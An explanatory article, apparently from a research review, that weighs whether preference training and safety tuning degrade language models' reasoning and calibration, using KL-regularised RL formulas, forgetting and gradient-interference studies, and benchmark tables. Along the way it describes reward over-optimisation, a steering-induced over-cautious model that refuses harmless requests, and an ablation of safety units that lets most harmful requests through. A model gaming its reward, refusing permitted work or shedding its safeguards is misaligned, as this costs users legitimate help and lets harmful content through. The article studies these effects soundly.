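# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback degrade the reasoning and metacognition of language models?

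## What is claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model to give answers that people prefer. Workers compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the workers choose. Most large developers use some form of RLHF to make their chatbots helpful, and the same round of training usually teaches them to decline dangerous requests.

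People have suspected for about as long that this training makes the model less capable in some way. One version of this suspicion, the overhead hypothesis, holds that safety training makes a model worse in general, even at algebra problems and logic puzzles that have nothing to do with danger. A related worry is that the training degrades metacognition, which is roughly a model's ability to judge what it knows and how sure it should be.

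"Got worse" can mean several things. A model may have lost the ability to solve a puzzle, it may have kept the ability but answer in a way that no longer shows it, or it may solve the puzzle as before but sound more certain of the answer. A user can't easily tell which has happened.

### How developers make an assistant

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous quantity of text. This takes months for the largest models and costs so much that developers don't repeat it. The result is the base model, which AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* calls "just a fancy autocomplete". It may have learned a great deal of chemistry, but it may respond to a chemistry question with more chemistry questions, because questions on the web often come in lists.

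Everything after that is post-training. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers to sample requests and the model learns to imitate them. Next, a worker reads two answers to the same request, say an explanation of photosynthesis for a child, and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The reward model can then replace the worker. The assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the model's output probabilities from moving too far from where they started. An OpenAI team described this procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions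 with human feedback* (2022).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of answers to adjust the model directly, with no separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. "Preference training" covers RLHF, DPO and related methods.

Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline or redirect harmful requests, whatever algorithm is used. *SafeChain* (2025) notes that developers can train a model to imitate example refusals, reward refusals during reinforcement learning, or do both. A single batch of preference comparisons may well favour politeness, accuracy and refusal together.

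The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no human preferences. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define a verifiable reward as one that comes from "a simple deterministic function instead of large models". The function might compare a final answer with the known solution, run a program against tests, or check that the text meets a stated constraint. Such checks exist mostly for problems with right and wrong answers, like the competition mathematics and coding exercises that *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives as examples. RLVR is a main part of training today's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It can also hide earlier damage. If preference training lowered a model's mathematics score by a few points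 and RLVR then raised it by twenty, the finished model would show only a gain.

Developers often publish a model in "base" and "instruct" versions. The difference between their scores can't be attributed to RLHF alone, because the instruct version has usually been through several of these stages. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), by Microsoft researchers, reports that the base version of GPT-4 scored 3–5% higher than the released model on medical questions. The researchers attributed this to training for both safety and instruction-following, and could not separate the two effects. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes a similar case with Meta's Llama 3. Cacioli compared the base and instruct versions and found that the instruct model's confidence was slightly less informative about its correctness than expected given its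 ability. Cacioli suggested that RLHF was the cause, but Meta's post-training of Llama 3 also included SFT and DPO, so any of these could be the cause.

A cleaner test would compare copies of one model saved just before and just after a single training stage. Another would compare the safety-tuned model with a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions but hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Developers rarely release such before-and-after copies or helpful-only models.

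### Where the claim comes from

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) made an early attempt to measure whether alignment (making a model behave as its developers want) imposes a "tax" on performance. Their study, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did not involve RLHF. They wrote fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and placed them before each test question. They also trained models to behave as if that text were always there. With the conversations added, the smaller models did significantly worse on Python coding problems, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did noticeably better. On a word-prediction test there was a small loss that hardly depended on model size, although trivial formatting choices changed the score much more than the conversations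 did. None of the conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, so the result has little bearing on refusal training, and Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance.

A few months later, OpenAI's researchers described the alignment tax in economic terms. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they called it an additional cost of aligning a model and reasoned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. They counted RLHF as a low-tax method. People now use the term more loosely for any loss of ability that comes from training a model to behave as its developers want.

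The idea reached a wider public through Sébastien Bubeck's account of asking GPT-4 to draw a unicorn. Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, had access to the model while OpenAI was still developing it. On Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast (2023), he recalled asking for the drawing in TikZ, a language for producing figures in mathematical papers out of code. He reasoned that nobody draws unicorns in TikZ, so the model could not be copying. The drawing was imperfect, but it had a horn, a tail and legs, and it persuaded him that the model had something like the concept of a unicorn. The wider set of tests became *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues. In a public talk on that work, Bubeck said that the unicorns improved as OpenAI went on training the model, then got worse when the training turned to safety.

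This is weak evidence. The drawings came from one prompt, people judged them by eye, and a language model's output varies between attempts. The months of work were also not spent on safety alone. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of the model's training to August 2022, and Fortune (2023) described the next six months as fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. Outsiders can't rerun the test many times on each intermediate version. A critic in Communications of the ACM made a related complaint that scientists could not seriously test the larger claims of *Sparks* without access to the training data. Still, Bubeck saw versions that almost nobody else saw, and drawing a unicorn in code is the sort of harmless, abstract task that the overhead hypothesis is about, so his story is a good reason to test the hypothesis.

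By mid-2023 users were complaining that ChatGPT had become stupider. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks and found large changes in the answers. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Kathleen McKeown guessed that OpenAI might have put safety first and that other abilities "got caught up in the mix". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for AI as Normal Technology, thought the same results showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but gave no evidence that it had lost any capability. Popular criticism expresses a mood and offers no measurements. Its usual word is "lobotomised", and newsletters such as Wilde Mind Press' *The Autopsy of the Leash* now describe aligned chatbots as wearing "the most expensive straitjacket in human history".

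### Four rival claims and one small puzzle

No published study appears to test a general "cognitive overhead" of safety tuning under that name. The closest concept is the safety tax, a drop in reasoning accuracy that *Safety Tax* (2025) reports after safety tuning a reasoning model. The overhead hypothesis therefore has to be assessed from related evidence, and it helps to know which of its predictions competing hypotheses don't make.

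An example puzzle is "All glims are torps, and no torps are vashes. Can a glim be a vash?" The puzzle is harmless, and memorised facts don't help to answer it because the words are invented.

The overhead hypothesis is, informally, that the model sorts every request into acceptable and unacceptable, and that this sorting uses up some resource even when the request is innocent. If this is right, a safety-tuned model should get puzzles like this wrong slightly more often than its helpful-only counterpart. It should also do slightly worse on algebra, translation and everything else, and rewording the question should not fully remove the loss. But the underlying intuition, that a model with more jobs does each one worse, is unreliable for neural networks. Bubeck gave a counterexample on the Microsoft Research podcast. His group trained one network on systems of linear equations and another on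 the equations plus all of Wikipedia. The second did far better, and could handle four or five variables after seeing only three. This experiment does not refute the hypothesis, because it mixed the material from the start and safety tuning comes late, but it does remove the reason to presume the hypothesis is true.

Small losses are also hard to detect. A score of 80% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a single test of that size could not reliably distinguish a one-point loss from chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard tests for models), of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

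Catastrophic forgetting is a different process that can produce some of the same symptoms. Neural networks can lose what they learned earlier when later training makes no use of it. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024), a paper on image generators, mentions this as one reason why further fine-tuning so easily removes a language model's safety training. The same process could remove its ability to reason logically. If forgetting is the cause, the model should get worse at logic puzzles only if its post-training data contained little like them, and it should keep the skills that the data did cover. Safety training would have no special role, since long fine-tuning on cookery might do the same harm. Adding logic puzzles to the training data should prevent most of the loss.

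Or the ability may be intact but hidden by the new habits. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that fine-tuning can "both elicit and suppress capabilities". A model with suppressed logic might reply that the answer depends on what one means by a vash, or surround a correct deduction with caveats that an automatic scorer can't read. Experimenters can test for this by asking the question differently. If the apparent loss disappears when they supply two worked examples or ask for a single word, the model never lost the ability.

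The last possibility is that scores on neutral problems stay level or rise. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports roughly this for safety tuning, where reasoning scores held up under reinforcement learning but often fell after imitation training on safety data.

These accounts can each be true of different tasks or models, and a drop in a single score fits the first three equally well. The accounts differ in whether the loss affects all subjects or only neglected ones, whether it persists when the wording changes, and whether it also appears in a helpful-only model.

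### Metacognition and its parts

Psychologists use "metacognition" for the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student monitors her thinking when she notices that she hasn't understood a paragraph, and controls it when she decides to reread the paragraph. A language model would do the equivalent if it detected that a step in a proof may be wrong, then redid the step or declined to answer. Researchers who study language models use the word loosely, as Liu and colleagues complain, sometimes just for asking a model to revise its answer. Three narrower abilities are easier to measure, and preference training could affect one without affecting the others.

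Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its rate of correct answers. For example, Askell and colleagues say a calibrated assistant should be correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Researchers can use the confidence a model states or compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, and the two can differ.

Discrimination, which Liu and colleagues call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A model that says "60% sure" to every question and gets 60 out of 100 right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. A model that says 99% whenever it is right and 90% whenever it is wrong, and is wrong half the time, is very overconfident. Its discrimination is still perfect, because a user who knows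 this pattern can pick out every mistake. If RLHF only raised all of a model's stated percentages without changing their order, it would worsen calibration but not discrimination, and a fixed correction to the percentages could reverse the damage. If the model had lost discrimination, no such correction would restore it.

Introspection means reporting a fact about one's own internal state that one could not have inferred from the text one was given. A chatbot that says it is a language model is not introspecting, because its training text and instructions supply that fact. Suppose an experimenter secretly adds the pattern of activity for "bread" to a model's internal computations, in a conversation that never mentions food, and asks whether anything seems unusual. A model that answers "bread" has reported something the text did not contain. Liu and colleagues describe experiments of this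 kind in which models sometimes succeed, but not reliably. They consider the effect of post-training on metacognitive ability "not yet well-established".

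## How could preference training harm abilities it does not target?

RLHF has a precise mathematical objective, and its optimal solution can be written as a one-line formula. The formula shows how perfect training would affect a model's answers to a harmless logic puzzle, and therefore where any loss of ability would have to come from.

### The best possible result of RLHF

For any prompt, a language model gives every possible answer a probability. RLHF adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

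*expected reward − β × KL(new model, old model)*

The expected reward is the average score that the reward model gives to the new model's answers. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old probability, averaged over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The developer chooses β, and a higher β means a larger penalty for the same divergence.

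Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show which probabilities maximise the objective:

*new probability = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z*

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the probabilities in this formula. The first term is fixed and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the model matches the formula exactly. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula applies to RLVR, which differs only in the source of the reward.

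The correct answer to the puzzle about glims, torps and vashes is no. In a hypothetical case, the model has three ways to reply, and the workers whose choices trained the reward model preferred answers that sounded complete and confident.

| Answer | Reward | Old probability | New probability, β = 0.5 | New probability, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and terse | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Correct but hedged | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
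| Wrong and confident | 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| *Chance of a correct answer* | | *0.80* | *0.47* | *0.73* |

At β = 0.5 the formula multiplies the three old probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.79, gives the new probabilities. The chance of a correct answer falls from 0.80 to about 0.47. At β = 2 the multipliers are much closer together, and the chance falls only to about 0.73. In both cases the training did what the developer asked, and the chance of a correct answer fell because the reward was highest for the incorrect one.

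Now suppose the reward model gives all three answers the same score. Every multiplier is then the same, Z cancels it, and the probabilities do not change. So if a developer rewards refusals of requests for bomb recipes, and the reward model scores all answers to the puzzle equally, perfect training does not change the probabilities of those answers. Korbak and colleagues give a similar example in which a developer forbids a chatbot to swear. In the ideal result, all texts without swear words keep their probabilities relative to one another.

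Harm to neutral tasks must therefore have one of two causes. The reward may be biased on those tasks too, as in the table. Or the training may miss the ideal result, which is likely, because the formula assumes that the developer can adjust the answers to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for bombs and for vashes, so a change made for one can affect the other. In RLHF, the "old model" is usually the model that comes out of SFT, so the KL penalty protects the abilities that remain after SFT but does not restore those that SFT damaged.

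### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills through new training, is the best-studied kind of spillover. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and reinforcement learning cause. They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on one new task each: mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. Some copies learned by SFT and others by reinforcement learning, from the same prompts. They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. They trained dozens of copies with different settings to compare ones that had learned the new task equally well.

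The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old scores. The SFT copies lost some of their old skills as they learned the new one, most of all in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues think the difference depends on how far the new model's outputs diverge from the old one's. They could predict how much a model had forgotten from the KL divergence between the two versions, measured on the new task alone. They tested this most carefully in a toy network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, which they then trained only to tell odd digits from even ones. KL accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the change in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, KL accounted for 71% of the variation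 in forgetting.

Reinforcement learning moves the model a shorter distance than SFT does because the model practises on its own answers. If a model can already solve a problem in two ways, one of which it uses often and the other rarely, and both earn the reward, reinforcement learning does not push it to change how often it uses each. An SFT dataset might contain only the rare method, or a third method that the model would never have used, and SFT would still pull the model towards that method. Two further experiments support this explanation. In the toy network, Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour, and the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, they trained the model with SimPO, a relative of DPO, using good and bad answers that all came from outside the model, and this caused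 about as much forgetting as SFT.

These experiments rewarded the model only for succeeding, with no human preferences and no explicit KL penalty, so they did not test RLHF. A preference reward is graded, so it can keep changing a model that already gives acceptable answers. The language models were also small, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a large shift on one task should disrupt others. Still, the results suggest that SFT is more likely to harm other abilities than the reinforcement learning in RLHF is, and they give some reason to suspect DPO when its preference pairs come from other models.

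If forgetting explains a loss after safety tuning, the loss should be larger when the developer teaches refusals by imitation rather than by reinforcement learning. Mixing earlier training data into the tuning should also reduce the loss. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers added pretraining text to RLHF to limit the losses they had seen on some benchmarks.

### Interference between gradients

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how a single step of safety tuning could make a model forget other abilities. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient, which lists how the error on the current task would change if each weight went up a little. The program then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If the gradients for safety and mathematics conflict, a step that reduces the safety error increases the mathematics error.

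Even in a network with only two weights, a training step that improves safety can make mathematics worse. Suppose the gradient of the mathematics error is (1, 0), so raising the first weight increases the error and changing the second has no effect. If the gradient of the safety error is (−3, 4), the safety step goes the opposite way, raising the first weight by 3 units for every 4 it lowers the second. For a small step, the safety error falls by 25 units (3² + 4²) for every 3 units the mathematics error rises.

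Sun and colleagues remove the part of the safety step that lies along the mathematics gradient, an operation called orthogonal projection. In the example, the remaining step lowers the second weight by 4 and leaves the first unchanged. The mathematics error stays the same and the safety error still falls by 16, although safety tuning becomes slower. In a real model, they calculate gradients on several small sets of questions about general abilities, remove all of those directions from the safety step, and periodically recalculate the gradients as the model changes.

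The protection is only approximate. It holds for small steps and for abilities that the sample questions represent. The projection also removes any part of the safety step that would have improved the mathematics. With SFT followed by DPO, it raised the average gain across their benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. These averages combine safety and general benchmarks, so they don't show how much general ability the method saved. Still, we would expect such a gain if conflicting gradients cause part of the alignment tax. Sun and colleagues claim no more than that, and they list poor data, badly specified objectives and miscalibrated refusals among the other possible causes.

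If this explanation is right, training should harm performance on tasks whose gradients oppose the safety gradient and improve it on tasks whose gradients align with it. The overhead hypothesis instead predicts a small loss on every task.

### Over-optimising a flawed reward

Forgetting and interference could harm a model even if its reward were faultless, and real rewards have many faults. According to Korbak and colleagues, workers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in OpenAI's 2022 study. In an Anthropic study from the same year, workers agreed with the researchers on only 63%. A reward model that learns from such judgments will make mistakes, and a language model trained hard against it will tend to learn outputs that it wrongly scores highly.

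Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, describe experiments by Gao and colleagues on this problem. As optimisation became stronger, the reward model's score could keep rising after the "gold" reward, a stand-in for what people really wanted, had levelled off or begun to fall. In the worked example, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 likewise raises the average reward but makes the answers worse.

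A KL penalty limits this damage by keeping the model close to the original, but it may not make the remaining changes any better targeted. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that, at the same KL distance from the original model, an explicit penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true reward. In practice, the penalty often does little more than stopping training early would.

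Safety tuning can lower scores on unrelated tasks in this way if the reward model learns to reward caution in general. Suppose a model declines to answer the vash puzzle 1% of the time, and the reward model gives any refusal a bonus of 0.5 over an answer. At β = 0.5, the odds of a refusal rise by a factor of 2.7, so the model declines about 2.7% of the time. Its score on the puzzle falls even though it can reason as well as before.

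Over-optimisation should get worse the harder a developer trains, and be most visible in subjects where workers can't easily tell a right answer from a plausible one. If it happens because workers like confident prose, a helpful-only model should have the problem too, even without safety training. RLVR avoids this problem wherever a program can check the answer reliably.

### Sharpening

Workers may also share a bias towards text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, split the reward into the true quality of an answer and a bonus for being typical:

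*reward = true quality + α × log(old probability)*

They use the base model's probability as the measure of typicality, since that model learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text. The number α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible result of RLHF gives:

*new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β*

If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and raising the probabilities to the power γ and rescaling them makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that γ is 2, and the workers see no difference in quality between the three answers to the vash puzzle. Squaring 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance of a correct answer rises from 0.80 to 0.89 because the model's most probable answer was already correct.

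The opposite happens with a trick question. If the model gives a familiar wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4, the same squaring cuts the chance of a correct answer to 0.31. So sharpening should improve scores on questions the base model usually gets right and lower them on questions it usually gets wrong, such as a famous riddle with one detail changed. It should also make creative writing less varied and push the probabilities of answer options towards 0 and 1.

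To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had equal ratings for correctness, yet raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. These estimates are good evidence that α is above zero, but they don't give the size of γ for a real chatbot, because γ also depends on β and on the scale of the reward, and because the estimates used probabilities per token while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

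More data might not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) observes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because the workers really have this preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable. This is consistent with the formula, but SFT on uniform example answers could have a similar effect.

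### Overhead at run time

The mechanisms so far change a model during training. Overhead, strictly speaking, would happen afterwards, every time the model answers.

Preference training might harm other abilities by competing with them for space in the network. A network represents information as patterns of activity across a limited number of units, so a pattern that marks a request as safe or dangerous could crowd out patterns needed to solve a puzzle. The competition can't be for computing time in a standard language model, which does the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not it has been trained to refuse. But a reasoning model could use up part of a limited chain of thought on questions of safety.

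An experiment in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) bears on the idea that safety competes with other abilities for space in a model, though it had a different purpose. Li and Kim identified units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that mattered for safety but not for general ability, and removed them. After they removed these units, 1.4% of those they considered, the share of harmful requests that got through rose from 15.5% to 86.5%. Average accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 61.2% to 57.6%, and in Llama-2-7B-Chat it fell from 58.3% to 56.9%. If the safety units had been competing with other work, removing them might have raised accuracy.

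This is weak evidence against overhead. Removing parts from a trained network can do harm for many reasons, and the remaining units don't learn to use the freed space without further training. Li and Kim themselves attribute the alignment tax to units switching from other work to safety during training. They suggest using the pretrained model's redundant units for safety instead, and estimate that about 20% of units are redundant. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also find that safety and reasoning share neurons, but they show the reverse effect, in which training in mathematics weakens a model's safety.

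None of these studies measures overhead at run time. An experimenter could measure it by blocking the model's safety processing only while it works on a puzzle, without changing the weights. If there is overhead, accuracy should rise more than it does when the experimenter blocks an unrelated pattern of the same size. If the model has lost the ability to solve the puzzle, the blocking should not restore it.

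### Is some loss unavoidable?

Srivastava and Aggarwal make a stronger claim than any of these mechanisms requires. They argue that RLHF concentrates a model's probability on a few high-reward answers, and that this "mathematically necessitates the pruning of the heavy-tailed distribution" of rarer answers, where diverse reasoning and obscure knowledge are found.

They derive this from the same formula as Korbak and colleagues, but the formula doesn't support it. The multiplier exp(reward ÷ β) is always greater than zero, so any answer that was possible before training stays possible. A rare answer becomes rarer only if its reward is low compared with those of the alternatives. RLHF can also spread probability more evenly across answers. Suppose a model gives a common answer 90% of the time and an obscure one 10% of the time. If the obscure answer's reward is 2.2 higher and β = 1, the two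 become about equally likely.

Korbak and colleagues show that without a KL penalty, a model maximizes reward by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect. A very low β, the weight on that penalty, has nearly the same effect. Sharpening is also a good reason to expect some narrowing in practice. But both effects depend on β and the data, which a developer can change. SFT doesn't make narrowing inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that fine-tuned models can end up too varied or not varied enough, depending on the model and the dataset.

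Srivastava and Aggarwal also treat an answer that a model seldom gives as knowledge that it has lost. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing just by asking for several responses with their probabilities, which suggests that much of the variety remained. Srivastava and Aggarwal also weaken their claim that the loss is necessary later in the paragraph where they make it, saying that developers need not accept lost capability as unavoidable.

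Experiments on safety tuning suggest that the necessary changes can be small. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses. Adding this direction at every token makes the model refuse everything, including harmless requests. Li, An and colleagues used this over-cautious version as a teacher. They selected the 50 tokens whose probabilities it raised most consistently, then trained the ordinary model on 100 harmful requests to match the teacher on those tokens only.

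Additional safety training reduced the average success rate of harmful requests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the average score on five general benchmarks rose from 68.9 to 69.2. On the three other models tested, the general average fell by 0.3 to 0.8 points. All four models had already been through their developers' safety tuning, so the experiment shows that further safety training can have little effect on general scores, but not what effect the original tuning had. The method restricts which output probabilities the training targets, but doesn't confine the resulting changes to a small set of weights.

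The same comparison included W-DOOR, another safety-tuning method, which left two Llama models about as safe as SafeSteer did. But it reduced their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 73% to 4% and from 66% to 1%. The models may have lost the ability to do arithmetic, or they may have stopped writing their answers in a form the scorer could read.

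## Do reasoning scores fall after RLHF?

Some reasoning scores fall after RLHF, though not in every model. The best-known losses come from InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, its large base model at the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that workers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. But the first version of RLHF used on these models lowered several benchmark scores, which the paper lists for each stage of training.

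### What InstructGPT lost

DROP was the benchmark closest to reasoning. One of its passages gives the share of a city's population in each of five age groups, and the question is which group is the second largest, so the model has to compare numbers rather than just copy a phrase. SQuAD has simpler questions about a passage, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description. The team also tested translation from French to English. They ran each test twice, once with the question alone and once with a few solved examples added.

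| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Base model | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, question alone | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD, question alone | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag, question alone | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
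| Translation, question alone | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct answers. The other scores measure how closely the model's words match a reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer loses points.

Without solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell by 14.5 points from the base model to the RLHF model, and 11.7 of those points were lost during SFT. But with four solved passages in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.9, slightly more than GPT-3. It could still do the task, but it needed examples to follow. The RLHF model scored 27.8 with the same number of examples. Either RLHF damaged the ability, or it left habits too strong for four examples to undo.

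The 8-point gap between SFT and RLHF on DROP is only a rough measure of what RLHF did, because RLHF started from a different version of the SFT model than the one in the table. The team trained the version in the table for 16 passes through the example answers, and the version used for RLHF for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

These losses, the most-cited example of an alignment tax, also have little to do with safety training. OpenAI told its workers to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, and it let the models comply with harmful requests, so the models had hardly learned to refuse anything.

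The last column shows scores after OpenAI changed the training to reduce these losses. At each training step, the team added a second gradient that made passages from GPT-3's pretraining data more probable. HellaSwag scores rose above the base model's, and SQuAD scores returned to the base model's level when the prompt included examples. Translation and DROP scores recovered only partly. Workers liked the resulting answers about as much as before, so most of the loss was not needed to make the model helpful.

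### Large models that gained

A month after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reported nearly the opposite. Anthropic's training did include safety. Some workers chose the more helpful of two answers, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two, which the training then discouraged.

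Bai and colleagues tested models of several sizes on seven benchmarks, including school science questions, exam questions from many subjects and HellaSwag. RLHF lowered the average score of the small models. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given only the question, and did about as well as before when also given examples. TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was the only benchmark on which these larger models did not improve.

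They also ran a good test of the overhead hypothesis. They took models with extra training on Python code, gave them RLHF on ordinary conversations that contained hardly any code, and asked them to complete short programs. The small models got worse at programming and the larger ones got better. If learning to refuse made models worse at every task, the large models should have become slightly worse at programming. The result doesn't rule out a small loss, because the same training also taught helpfulness, which could have improved performance enough to hide it.

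The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) makes a similar comparison. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. The difference reflects every change between the two versions, so a loss in one stage could have cancelled a gain in another. The result also doesn't contradict the 3–5% loss that Microsoft's researchers found on medical questions, since an average over many exams can stay level while scores in one subject fall.

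### Losses that grow with the reward

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) makes a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's, because it measures the same model just before and during preference training. The team started with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and used SFT to teach it to follow instructions. The model then generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each, and the team trained the model to imitate those answers. They repeated this process many times, using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

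As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then dropped. Whether preference training appeared to improve or harm common sense therefore depended on when training stopped.

In this method the model learns from its own answers, which Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments suggest should protect it from forgetting. The difference is probably the graded reward. The reward model always ranks one of the 32 answers highest, so the model keeps changing even when all of them are good. Lin and colleagues found a smaller alignment tax with DPO, which is some evidence against the suspicion that DPO causes as much forgetting as SFT.

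They then compared ways to reduce the loss of old abilities, including stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small add-on to the network, and training the model to keep its old output probabilities. These methods all protected the old abilities but reduced the reward somewhat. The simplest method, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF, was nearly always the best compromise. If a weight was 0.2 before and 0.6 after, an equal average sets it to 0.4.

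Averaging only the lowest third of the network's layers with those of the earlier version improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. At least part of the drop in benchmark scores was therefore unnecessary for better behaviour. But the recovery does not show that the RLHF model had kept its old abilities in some hidden form, because the averaging may have restored them from the earlier version's weights.

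Averaging recovered only a small part of the loss in larger models. Lin and colleagues applied a refined version of it to Zephyr-7B-β, which its developers had trained with DPO. The model's scores rose by 1.5 points in reading comprehension, 0.7 in translation and 0.2 in common sense, and its answers did slightly better than before in a head-to-head comparison with GPT-4's. Lin and colleagues say their method reduces the tax but does not eliminate it.

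### Turning preference training up and down

More recent open projects separate the training stages more clearly. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a recipe with distinct SFT, preference-training and RLVR stages, and its developers released models, data and code, so outsiders can study the stages. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built models in which the strength of the preference training can be adjusted afterwards.

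They started from four base models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and gave each one SFT on a large set of chats and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They confined the DPO to one extra layer and froze everything else. The network can then calculate its scores for the next token twice, once with the extra layer and once without, and combine the two:

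*combined score = λ × score with DPO + (1 − λ) × score without DPO*

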